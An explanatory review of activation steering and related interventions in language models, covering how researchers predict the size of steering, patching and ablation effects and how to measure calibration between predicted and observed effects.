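# Predicted and observed effect sizes in activation steering

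## What are steering, ablation and editing, and what does it mean to predict their effects?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. A researcher finds a list of numbers associated with some behaviour, such as giving concise answers, and adds it to the model's internal state. Researchers use steering and related interventions, including activation patching, ablation and weight editing, to control models and to test explanations of how models work. Both uses depend on what researchers expect the intervention to do. They may expect only that answers will get shorter, or they may predict a number that can be compared with the size of the observed change.

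### Inside a language model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note in their introduction for beginners. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

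vector after a layer = vector before it + attention's output + MLP's output

with all four vectors taken at the same token position. The running total at one position is the residual stream. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token appended to the text.

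Researchers often care about two candidate answers rather than the whole vocabulary. They then use the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes it as a frequent readout in studies of a model's circuits. Under softmax, if the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is L, then "Paris" is e^L times as probable as "Rome", so a difference of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable.

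### Four kinds of intervention

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient, the number that scales v. The vector v is usually a difference of means. To steer towards concise answers, a researcher records activations at one layer while the model processes concise answers and then long-winded ones, averages each set, and subtracts the long-winded average from the concise one. A positive α should then push new answers towards brevity and a negative α away from it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) built v from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice questions, identical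 except for the answer letter at the end, so that the quirks of any one pair would average out.

The added vector affects the output directly, because it stays in the running total through the last layer, and indirectly, because the later layers respond to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the state just before the final normalisation and unembedding as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers contribute. The αv term is easy to calculate in advance, but R(α) is much harder.

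Activation patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Doing this for every layer and position takes many runs. Attribution patching reduces that number by using gradients to estimate the results.

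The measured effect of copying an activation depends on the direction of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a circuit that needs two components, A and B, to produce the right answer. Copying A's activation from a good run into a run where both components have gone wrong has no effect, because B is still wrong. Copying A's activation from the bad run into the good one has a large effect, because it breaks the answer. Anyone forecasting A's effect therefore has to specify the direction.

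Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, so it is a form of patching. Because these methods intervene differently on the same component, their measured effects need not match.

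Editing changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so its effect persists across every later prompt. Meng and colleagues edit one MLP layer, which they treat as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is a vector that stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle. They search for a value v (not a steering vector) that makes the model complete the relevant sentence with "Paris" instead of "Seattle" when the layer outputs it. They then change the layer's weight matrix W so that Wk = v, while disturbing the other stored associations as little as possible.

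### Measuring the change

The observed effect of an intervention is a behavioural measure's value with the intervention minus its value without it. For questions with two fixed answers, the natural measure is the logit difference. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) define the steering effect on a prompt as the steered logit difference minus the unsteered one.

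Concision can't be measured by comparing two fixed answers, so many researchers ask a second language model, the judge, to grade each response. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use a scale from 1 to 4 and average the four grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so a response can score 2.6. The third common measure is the share of outputs that show the behaviour. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering.

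These measures don't convert neatly into one another. If a model is choosing between just two answers, adding 2 to the logit difference can raise one answer's probability from 27% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They prefer logit differences partly because components add to the residual stream and their contributions roughly add up in logits too. Ong and colleagues treat judge scores as ordinal, meaning that a 3 is better than a 2 but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

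The prompts matter about as much as the measure. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people modify it, at one layer and with a coefficient of +1. With no system prompt, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83. With a system prompt that already asked for corrigible behaviour, it rose from 0.79 to 0.93, and with one that asked for the opposite, from 0.53 to 0.59. The same vector and coefficient therefore produced rises of 26, 14 and 6 percentage points. A ceiling might explain why the second rise was smaller than the first, but not why the third was, since it started from a similar probability to the first. The test had only 50 questions, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector does not account for how much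 of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone may not determine what the model does.

Averages also obscure how much the effect varies between prompts. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, and the average effect across them was positive. But the logit difference moved the wrong way for about a third of prompts, and this fraction ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

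A coefficient of 1 also does not represent the same steering strength for every vector. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors taken from a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate activations with and without a concept. On two of their three models, the probe vectors needed coefficients roughly 20 times larger for comparable effects. Readers therefore need to know the measure, prompts and coefficient to interpret an effect size. Ong and colleagues report all three for an example similar to the concision one. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the judge's score for giving examples by 0.92 points, averaged over a fixed set of prompts, across the full range of coefficients that kept the text fluent.

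### Direction, order and size

Suppose a researcher has two candidate vectors for concision, A and B, and a judge that grades concision from 1 to 4. Before steering, the researcher could make three predictions.

The weakest prediction is that both vectors will raise the concision score, which specifies only the direction of the effect. A random guess would be right half the time for each vector, and the results of Braun and colleagues show that even a prediction of direction can be wrong on individual prompts.

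A more specific prediction is about order, for example that vector A will raise the score more than vector B. Checking it requires only a ranking of the observed effects. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between vectors, but it doesn't show that the predicted sizes are accurate, because the order would be the same if every forecast were ten times too large.

A prediction of size gives a number in the units of the measure. For example, a researcher might predict that, at a coefficient of 1 on these prompts, A will add 0.8 points and B will add 0.4. If the observed gains are 0.4 and 0.2, the researcher predicted the direction and order correctly, but both effects were half the predicted size. This is called shrinkage. The calibration slope, which is the slope of a line fitted to observed effects as a function of predicted ones, would be 0.5. Only predictions of size can be calibrated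 in this sense, because predictions of direction or order contain no magnitude to compare with the result.

Where might such a number come from? One source is the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes in response to a very small nudge. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) sets out the formula for a feature, a direction that a trained dictionary has found and that tends to respond to one concept:

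change in the feature ≈ α × (gradient of the feature · steering direction)

The same reasoning works for any smooth measure. If a concision measure rises by 0.1 per unit of coefficient near zero, the forecast for a coefficient of 4 is 0.4. This forecast extrapolates linearly to a large coefficient, but the formula holds only for small changes. The paper uses the formula to motivate its choice of predictors and doesn't treat the output as a forecast.

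The broader assumption behind such forecasts is that distance along a direction encodes how strongly the model expresses a behaviour. Braun (2025) calls this property scalability in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and notes that it may saturate, so that moving further changes little. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive from a simplified model that the probability of the target concept should follow an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows, and they observed mostly S-shaped curves in real language models. Their result predicts that the effect will level off, as well as its direction, but a practitioner still can't use it to calculate how many points a given coefficient will add on a new model.

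### Forecasts before steering and forecasts during it

Predictions also differ in when they are made. Ong and colleagues make theirs before any steering, from the steering vector and unsteered text. They state that they predict the direction and relative order of side effects, not calibrated sizes.

Fan and colleagues generate up to six tokens with the vector switched on, compare the resulting activations with unsteered ones for the same text, and predict whether the full answer will show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. This can avoid most of the work of generating and grading full answers, but it can't predict a vector's effect before the vector has been used. It also predicts one of three categories, so there is no predicted effect size to calibrate.

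Researchers often choose steering coefficients by trial and error. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which is to measure performance at evenly spaced coefficients between −2 and 2 and keep the largest one in the range where performance is still rising. Turner and colleagues tuned both the coefficient and the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, then limited the coefficient because larger values degraded the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2026) still call the choice of coefficient "largely heuristic". Sweeping over coefficients produces observed effects, and the result becomes a prediction only if someone uses it to forecast a new case and then checks the forecast.

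Most steering papers predict only the direction of an effect. They test whether adding the vector increases the behaviour and subtracting it reduces it, and they report effect sizes without having predicted them. The studies that do predict effect sizes mostly concern patching, ablation and changes to individual features, so much of the evidence on whether these predictions are accurate has to come from those related methods.

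## How do you measure whether predicted effects match observed ones?

When researchers predict the effects of several interventions and then run them, each intervention yields a pair of numbers: the predicted effect and the observed one. If both are in the same units, such as points on a judge's scale, a straight line fitted through the pairs summarises how well they match:

observed effect = a + b × predicted effect + residual

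In the fitted line observed = a + b × predicted, b is the calibration slope. If b is 0.5, two interventions whose predicted effects differ by 2 points have observed effects that differ by 1 point on average. The intercept a is the line's value at a prediction of zero. The residuals, which form the scatter around the line, are the differences between the observed effects and the line's values. Good predictions have an intercept near 0, a slope near 1 and little scatter.

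Scatter is easy to neglect because the slope and intercept can both be ideal even when individual predictions are far off. *Single-center versus multi-center data sets for molecular prognostic modeling*, a simulation study from medicine, scores predictions with the same line and warns that the slope describes only the average association, while the variance around it can seriously harm a single patient's prognosis. Scatter matters for the same reason to someone deploying one steering vector, who also depends on a single prediction.

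### Two studies with the same slope

Suppose two studies each predict effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points for five interventions. In the "halved" study, the observed effects are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. In the "scrambled" study, they are 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3. The calibration slope is 0.5 in both studies.

In the halved study, every observed effect is exactly half its predicted size, so the correlation is 1 and the intercept is 0. Halving the predictions makes them match the observed effects.

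In the scrambled study, the intercept is 1.5 and the correlation is 0.5. Predicted and observed effects both average 3, so the predictions aren't inflated on average. The slope is below 1 because the predictions rank some interventions in the wrong order. The intervention with the largest predicted effect, 5, had an observed effect of only 3, while one predicted at 2 had an observed effect of 4. Halving the predictions makes them 1.5 points too low on average and raises the typical error (the root mean square) from 1.41 to 1.94 points. Using the whole fitted line, 1.5 + 0.5 × prediction, lowers the error to 1.22, which is only slightly better than the 1.41 from predicting 3 points for every intervention.

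A slope of 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself mean that effects are half as large as predicted. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reported a slope of 0.531 for gradient-based estimates, with an R² of 0.27. That R² is much closer to the scrambled study's 0.25 than to the halved study's 1.

The intercept, a, is also easy to mistake for the average error. The average of observed minus predicted is a + (b − 1) × the average prediction, so in the scrambled study the intercept is 1.5 but the average error is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.

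### Where the calibration slope comes from

The calibration slope comes from medicine, where researchers use it to check models that predict a patient's risk. *Validation of clinical prediction models* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020) traces it to a 1958 paper in which Cox proposed regressing yes-or-no outcomes on predicted probabilities. Cox called the slope a measure of "spread" and didn't use the word calibration. The predictions varied too much if the slope was below 1 and too little if it was above 1.

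Stevens and Poppe would like to drop the name "calibration slope", because it encourages people to report the slope alone. Of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term, 17 gave no other measure of calibration. To show why the slope alone is not enough, they took an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home, which had a slope of 1.015 on one dataset. When they added 30 mm Hg to every prediction, the equation overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015.

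In medicine, calibration usually concerns probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that if a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them should have the event. Nobody can check that risk against one patient, who either has the event or doesn't. Effect sizes are easier to check, because a researcher can compare a predicted gain of 0.8 points directly with an observed gain of 0.5. The clinical slope is also on a different scale. *External validation of clinical prediction models* explains that the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome fits the line to log-odds. So when Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart disease model with a slope of 0.63, they mean that its predicted risks were too extreme, not that the true risks were 63% as large.

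*Development and validation of a proposed rule for estimating central venous pressure* is a closer precedent for effect sizes because pressure is continuous. It regresses observed pressure on predicted pressure in 177 pairs of measurements and examines the slope, intercept, R² and average difference. It also plots the pairs with a smooth curve beside the straight line. The curve is useful because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, predictions can be inaccurate over part of the range even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1. This could easily happen in steering, where effects often level off as the coefficient grows. Small predictions might then be accurate and large ones much too high, and a single line would partly average out that difference.

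Steering papers also use "calibrate" to mean choosing a coefficient. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tests a way of dividing credit for an output among features, calibrates its steering multiplier by trying 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a typical activation on training examples. Ong and colleagues' "calibrated window" is the widest range of coefficients over which the text does not degenerate. Neither procedure compares a predicted effect with an observed one. Ong and colleagues also fit slopes of judge scores on steering coefficients. These slopes measure the observed effect per unit of coefficient, and a calibration slope would compare those effects with predictions.

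### What other measures of agreement leave out

Many studies report a single measure, such as a correlation. The table below applies several measures to the halved and scrambled studies and to two others. In every study, the predicted effects are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Error means observed minus predicted.

| Observed effects | Slope | Intercept | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine | Mean error | Modelling efficiency |
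|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Scrambled: 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 2 | −1 |
| Two signs wrong: 1, −2, 3, −4, 5 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −2.4 | −0.5 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow some rising straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. Spearman correlation does the same for ranks, so it also ignores the spacing between effects. Both equal 1 in the halved and shifted studies, where every prediction is wrong. In a medical example from Van Calster and colleagues, two models of cardiovascular risk ranked patients almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But one overestimated risk, and at the usual threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment,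 compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

Cosine similarity treats the predictions and the observations as two vectors and measures the angle between them, so multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the score. It can be misleadingly high when most effects have the same sign, because it doesn't subtract each vector's average first. The scrambled study scores 0.91 on cosine similarity but 0.5 on either correlation.

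Mean error has the opposite weakness. It detects a general overestimate, but positive and negative errors cancel. The scrambled study therefore has a mean error of 0, although its predictions miss by 1.2 points on average. Averaging the absolute errors avoids this.

Taking absolute values of the effects themselves is riskier. Syed and colleagues rank connections inside a model by the absolute value of their predicted effects. That makes sense for finding which connections matter, but it treats a connection that raises the logit difference by 2 the same as one that lowers it by 2. In the last row of the table, the absolute values match perfectly even though two of the five signs are wrong. When two kinds of intervention should have opposite effects, it is better to use a sign convention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* does this by reversing the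 sign of ablation effects before correlating them with predictions.

Another option is to report sign and size separately. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares gradient-based predictions with the observed effects of steering individual features. When steering changed a feature by about its highest natural activation, predictions had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, observed effects differed from predictions by more than half in most cases. A rank correlation might have missed these errors in size.

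The last column is modelling efficiency. *Misuse of coefficient of determination for empirical validation of models* (McPhee and Walmsley, 2017) recommends it over the squared correlation. It is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the observations from their mean. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the observed average every time scores 0. Some papers call this quantity R², so readers need to check which definition a paper used. Modelling efficiency penalises errors in the size of predicted effects, but it doesn't show whether those errors are easy to fix. For example, the halved study has the worst score in the table, −4.5, although multiplying its predictions by a single constant would raise the score to 1.

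### Which variable goes on which axis

Least squares treats the two variables differently, so swapping them gives a different line. With r for the correlation, the two slopes are:

observed on predicted: r × (spread of observed ÷ spread of predicted)

predicted on observed: r × (spread of predicted ÷ spread of observed)

The product of the two regression slopes is r². In the scrambled study, both slopes are 0.5. A researcher who regressed predicted effects on observed ones and then rearranged the equation would conclude that observed effects grow twice as fast as predicted ones, whereas regressing observed effects on predicted ones shows them growing half as fast. The two fits agree only when the points lie exactly on a line, as in the halved study.

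Ecologists and hydrologists have argued about whether to regress observed values on predicted ones or the reverse. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, say that observed values belong on the vertical axis and that the reverse regression gives the wrong slope and intercept. They made artificial observations by adding random noise to the numbers from 1 to 60, then used a regression to generate predictions. Regressing observations on predictions gave a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the reverse did not.

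Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, call this result an artefact of the experiment and argue for the reverse. They calculate that the reversed slope should be about 0.56 with this amount of noise, simply because of how regression works. They give the example of a model of the river Zwalm in Belgium that underestimated high flows and overestimated low ones. When they regressed observed flows on simulated flows, the line lay close to the diagonal, which made the model look better than it was.

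Regressing observed effects on predicted ones estimates what effect to expect from a given prediction, while the reverse regression estimates what was predicted for a given observed effect. A researcher deciding whether to steer has the prediction but not the outcome, so the first regression is the relevant one. The reverse regression would also penalise good forecasts. If observed effects equal predictions plus unpredictable noise, the slope of observed on predicted is 1, while the reversed slope equals r² and falls as the noise grows. The river example still shows that a slope near 1 can go with predictions that miss the extremes. Pauwels and colleagues recommend also reporting bias, root mean square error and correlation, which is good advice whichever regression is used.

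### How noise limits agreement

Observed effects are measured using a limited set of prompts, randomly sampled text and an imperfect judge, so repeating an experiment gives somewhat different numbers. Even predictions that equaled the true effects wouldn't match one set of measurements perfectly.

Ong and colleagues estimate this limit by splitting their prompts into two halves, measuring the effects on each half and correlating the results. If that correlation is r, the highest correlation a forecast could be expected to reach is

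ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

The fraction inside the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how well two experiments would agree if each used the full set of prompts. The square root applies because a perfect forecast would have no measurement noise, so only the observed effects are noisy. For predictions about new steering vectors on Gemma-3-4B, r was 0.52 and the ceiling was 0.827, so a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and observed effects would be almost as good as possible with these data.

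The ceiling also depends on how detailed the predictions are. When Ong and colleagues measured effects on the same model separately for each type of prompt, the two halves correlated at 0.66. The correlation fell to 0.28 after they subtracted each vector's average effect on each behaviour, which left only the differences between prompt types. They cite this poor reproducibility as their reason for evaluating rankings rather than sizes.

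Noise in the observed effects lowers the correlation and makes the slope uncertain, but unlike noise in the predictions, it doesn't systematically pull the slope towards zero. In the scrambled study, the slope of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.5, so five interventions are too few to distinguish it from either 0 or 1. A calibration slope therefore needs a confidence interval, and a smooth curve needs even more data. For yes-or-no outcomes, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to draw a precise curve. For small datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope.

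### Correcting predictions with pilot interventions

If predictions are wrong mainly in scale or offset, a researcher can run some pilot interventions, fit an intercept a and a slope b, and replace each later prediction p with a + b × p. Medical researchers make similar corrections. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* notes that the slope may serve as a shrinkage factor for future predictions. In *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, a study of pesticide poisoning, the model had a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of 0.00 for the 96 patients used to build it, but 0.547 and −1.20 for 42 others. The researchers multiplied the model's coefficients by 0.547 and re-estimated the intercept.

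Corrections need to be tested on new data. The perfect result on the first group was guaranteed, because least squares always gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data used to fit the correction, even if the correction is useless elsewhere.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, used gradients to predict the effects of changing activations at 32 combinations of layer and token position in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. At the larger of two intervention sizes, the observed effects were smaller than predicted. Erramilli then multiplied all the predictions by one number, fitted on 72 pilot interventions. This raised the average R² on 32 unseen interventions from 0.818 to 0.960, close to the 0.969 from re-estimating the individual effects. Fitting the number on only eight pilots gave 0.948. Rescaling predictions doesn't change a squared correlation, so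 this R² must penalise predictions for being too large or too small.

Erramilli's correction has a slope but no offset. This suits gradient-based predictions, because the predicted and actual effects are both zero when the intervention has size zero. The best slope depended on the size of the intervention, so a slope fitted at one steering coefficient may be wrong at another. At the smaller size, the uncorrected predictions already reached an R² of 0.943, and the correction raised it only to 0.963.

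A shared slope can't fix predictions that miss how components interact. Erramilli also ablated groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small while the model chose between two names to complete a sentence. The simple prediction for removing two groups together is the sum of their separate effects. For the heads that promote the correct name and their backups, the predicted fall in the logit difference was 0.813 and the observed fall was 1.869. For the heads that promote the correct name and a group that suppresses copied names, the predicted rise was 1.966 and the observed rise was 0.136. The first prediction was too small by a factor of 2.3 and the second too large by a factor of about 14, so no shared slope could correct both. Adding a term for the interaction between the promoting and suppressing heads cut the average absolute error on unseen ablations from 0.386 to 0.259.

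Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the number of corrections needed to bring the error on unseen interventions within a chosen tolerance. It is zero if the original predictions are good enough and one if a single multiplier is enough. If no set of multipliers works, the prediction method needs new terms, such as interactions.

Erramilli's one test of steering gave a simpler result. He added combinations of eight vectors to Qwen-2.5-7B, each contrasting harmful with benign prompts at a different layer. He then measured how much more probable the opening words of a refusal were than those of a compliant answer. He fitted an additive model of the vectors' effects, with corrections for scale, at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0. It reached an R² of 0.983 on new combinations and prompts at 0.75, and interaction terms did not detectably improve it. This is encouraging, but the test strength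 lay between the two fitted strengths, and the measure covered only the start of the answer. Predicting a judge's score for a full response at a higher, untried strength would be harder.

### Predictions without units

Some methods produce a score that isn't an effect size, such as the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, while the observed effect may be in judge points. A line fitted to the two has a slope in points per unit of cosine similarity, so a slope of 1 has no special meaning. Multiplying the score by ten would divide the slope by ten without changing how good the predictions are. Chemists use "calibration slope" in this sense. Stevens and Poppe mention a glucose sensor with a slope of 8.7 nanoamperes per millimolar, which is used to convert an electric current into a concentration.

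A score like this must first be converted into effect units, using a conversion fitted on one set of interventions and tested on another. Ong and colleagues do this for cosine similarity. They leave out one behaviour, fit an intercept and slope to the effects among the others, and use that line to predict the effects involving the missing behaviour. They repeat this for each behaviour and calculate a single R² from all the predictions. A score with no predictive value gets an R² slightly below zero. Regressing the observed effects on these predictions would then give a true calibration slope, ideally 1.

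The main forecasting method in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* omits scaling factors that are the same for every steering vector, so its raw scores would have to be converted before they could be compared directly with observed effects. The paper instead evaluates its predictors with Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and so requires no common unit.

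## Can the success and strength of steering be predicted in advance?

The simplest numerical forecast for a steering vector is that it will work as well on new prompts as it did on old ones. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) collected the data to test this on two chat models and 40 datasets, most of which cover one behaviour each. They steered at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the average logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. They call the slope of this line steerability, so a steerability of 2 means that raising the coefficient by 1 raises the logit difference by 2.

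They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and measured steerability again. They plotted the new values against the old ones, with a line showing where the two are equal. This is in effect a calibration plot, with the old steerability as the predicted effect and the new steerability as the observed effect, in the same units. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, so behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed that way. Steering generally worked less well on the changed prompts, although some datasets were well above the line and others well below it. The rank correlations don't show how much of the effect carried over on average, which would require a calibration slope.

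The effect of steering on an individual prompt is much harder to predict. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts. Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer was labelled A and which B, but the vector for corrigibility still worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when its answer was A. Label effects like these explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

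### Forecasts from the training examples

Predicting the effect before any steering requires other information, such as the activations used to build the vector. Braun and colleagues tested two predictors of this kind on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the 36 multiple-choice datasets where steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of prompts. Each vector was the average activation difference across 250 pairs of examples with opposite answers.

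Their first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. It is near 1 if all the differences point the same way and lower if they scatter. The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the examples that show the behaviour from those that don't. Braun and colleagues project each activation onto the line through the two groups' averages and calculate

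d′ = distance between the two averages ÷ typical spread within a group

If the averages are 2 units apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and the groups barely overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and they overlap heavily.

Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average changes in the logit difference and fewer prompts moving the wrong way. Braun reports in his thesis that these rank correlations are statistically significant. On the six most steerable datasets, the average change was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how he wrote the training prompts, and 9.5% to 22.5% of test prompts moved the wrong way. A change of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 8, and one of 3.15 by about 23. On the six least steerable datasets, around half the prompts moved the wrong way, and some ways of writing the training prompts gave a negative average change.

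There is a fairly mundane reason why directional agreement might predict effect size. Since the steering vector is the average of the differences, it follows that

length of steering vector = average of (length of each difference × its cosine similarity with the vector)

Suppose every difference has a length of 10. If the differences' average cosine similarity with the steering vector is 0.8, the steering vector has a length of 8; if it is 0.3, the length is 3. At a coefficient of 1, the first vector therefore moves the activation 2.7 times as far as the second. Braun notes that disagreement shortens the vector, and he found that the more steerable datasets also had longer individual differences. Some of the larger effects may therefore come from longer vectors rather than a cleaner representation of the behaviour. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would help separate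 these explanations.

Another of Braun's results suggests that raising the agreement between the differences does not improve steering. He raised it by adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts. With some of these prompts, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 pairs for most datasets. But no style of prompt produced clearly better steering than the others. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviours when all the vectors are made the same way, but misleading for comparing different ways of making them.

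The original study covered one model and one layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended it to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 38 datasets and many layers. They built each vector from half of a dataset and measured steerability, again as a slope, on the other half. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

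signal-to-noise ratio = (length of steering vector)² ÷ total variance within the two groups

The correlation between steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model, and for directional agreement it ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76, so a straight line fitted to the data accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. Removing average differences between layers lowered this correlation only to 0.74, as did removing average differences between datasets. A few easy datasets or good layers are therefore unlikely to have produced the whole result.

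Bhattarai and Alhanai also examined why the ratio works, using artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. This supports the idea that noisy examples give a vector that points partly away from the true direction. However, the ratio's numerator includes the vector's length, so the concern about length applies here too.

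None of these predictors is in units of logit difference, so predicting the size of an effect would require fitting a conversion. Bhattarai and Alhanai report correlations, which show that a conversion might work but not how large its errors would be on a new behaviour. They also measured only multiple-choice answers, and a vector with high steerability on these could still make longer answers less fluent.

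### Forecasts from the model's own vocabulary

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens to predict where steering will work. The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Billa's predictor is the share of prompts for which that token is the right answer, and it requires neither training nor steering.

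The reasoning is that a steering vector can raise an answer's probability if the unembedding step turns the vector into a higher logit for that answer. If the logit lens already gives the right answers, the model represents the concept in a form that the unembedding step can use. Otherwise, the model may still contain the information, but adding the vector may not move the output in the intended direction.

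Billa built 24 pairs of categories with matched templates and similar numbers of examples. For each, he compared the predictor at its best layer with the largest increase in the target token's probability from steering. Across five models, the rank correlations between the two were 0.86 to 0.91. On Llama-8B, the predictor reached 0.70 for a concept about continents, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points. For concepts about whether numbers are odd or even, the predictor stayed below 0.05 and steering typically added less than 1 point. The predictor on Qwen-1.5B also had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the steering effects on Llama-8B, so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model first.

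But the correlation was only 0.18, and not statistically significant, when Billa compared concepts that differed in their prompts and number of possible answers, such as arithmetic and geography. He attributes this to the differences between the tasks and designed the matched pairs to remove them. Matching is a sensible way to test the mechanism, but someone choosing between real steering vectors usually has unmatched concepts. The method also needs single-token answers, which rules out most behaviours people want to steer, such as concision.

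### How the effect changes with the coefficient

The predictors so far give one number for each vector or layer, but the outcome also depends on the coefficient. The relationship between coefficient and outcome is called a dose-response curve, and it tends to have three stages. At low coefficients, the answer is fluent but doesn't show the intended behaviour. At higher coefficients, the behaviour appears and the answer still makes sense. If the coefficient increases further, the answer becomes repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant to the question.

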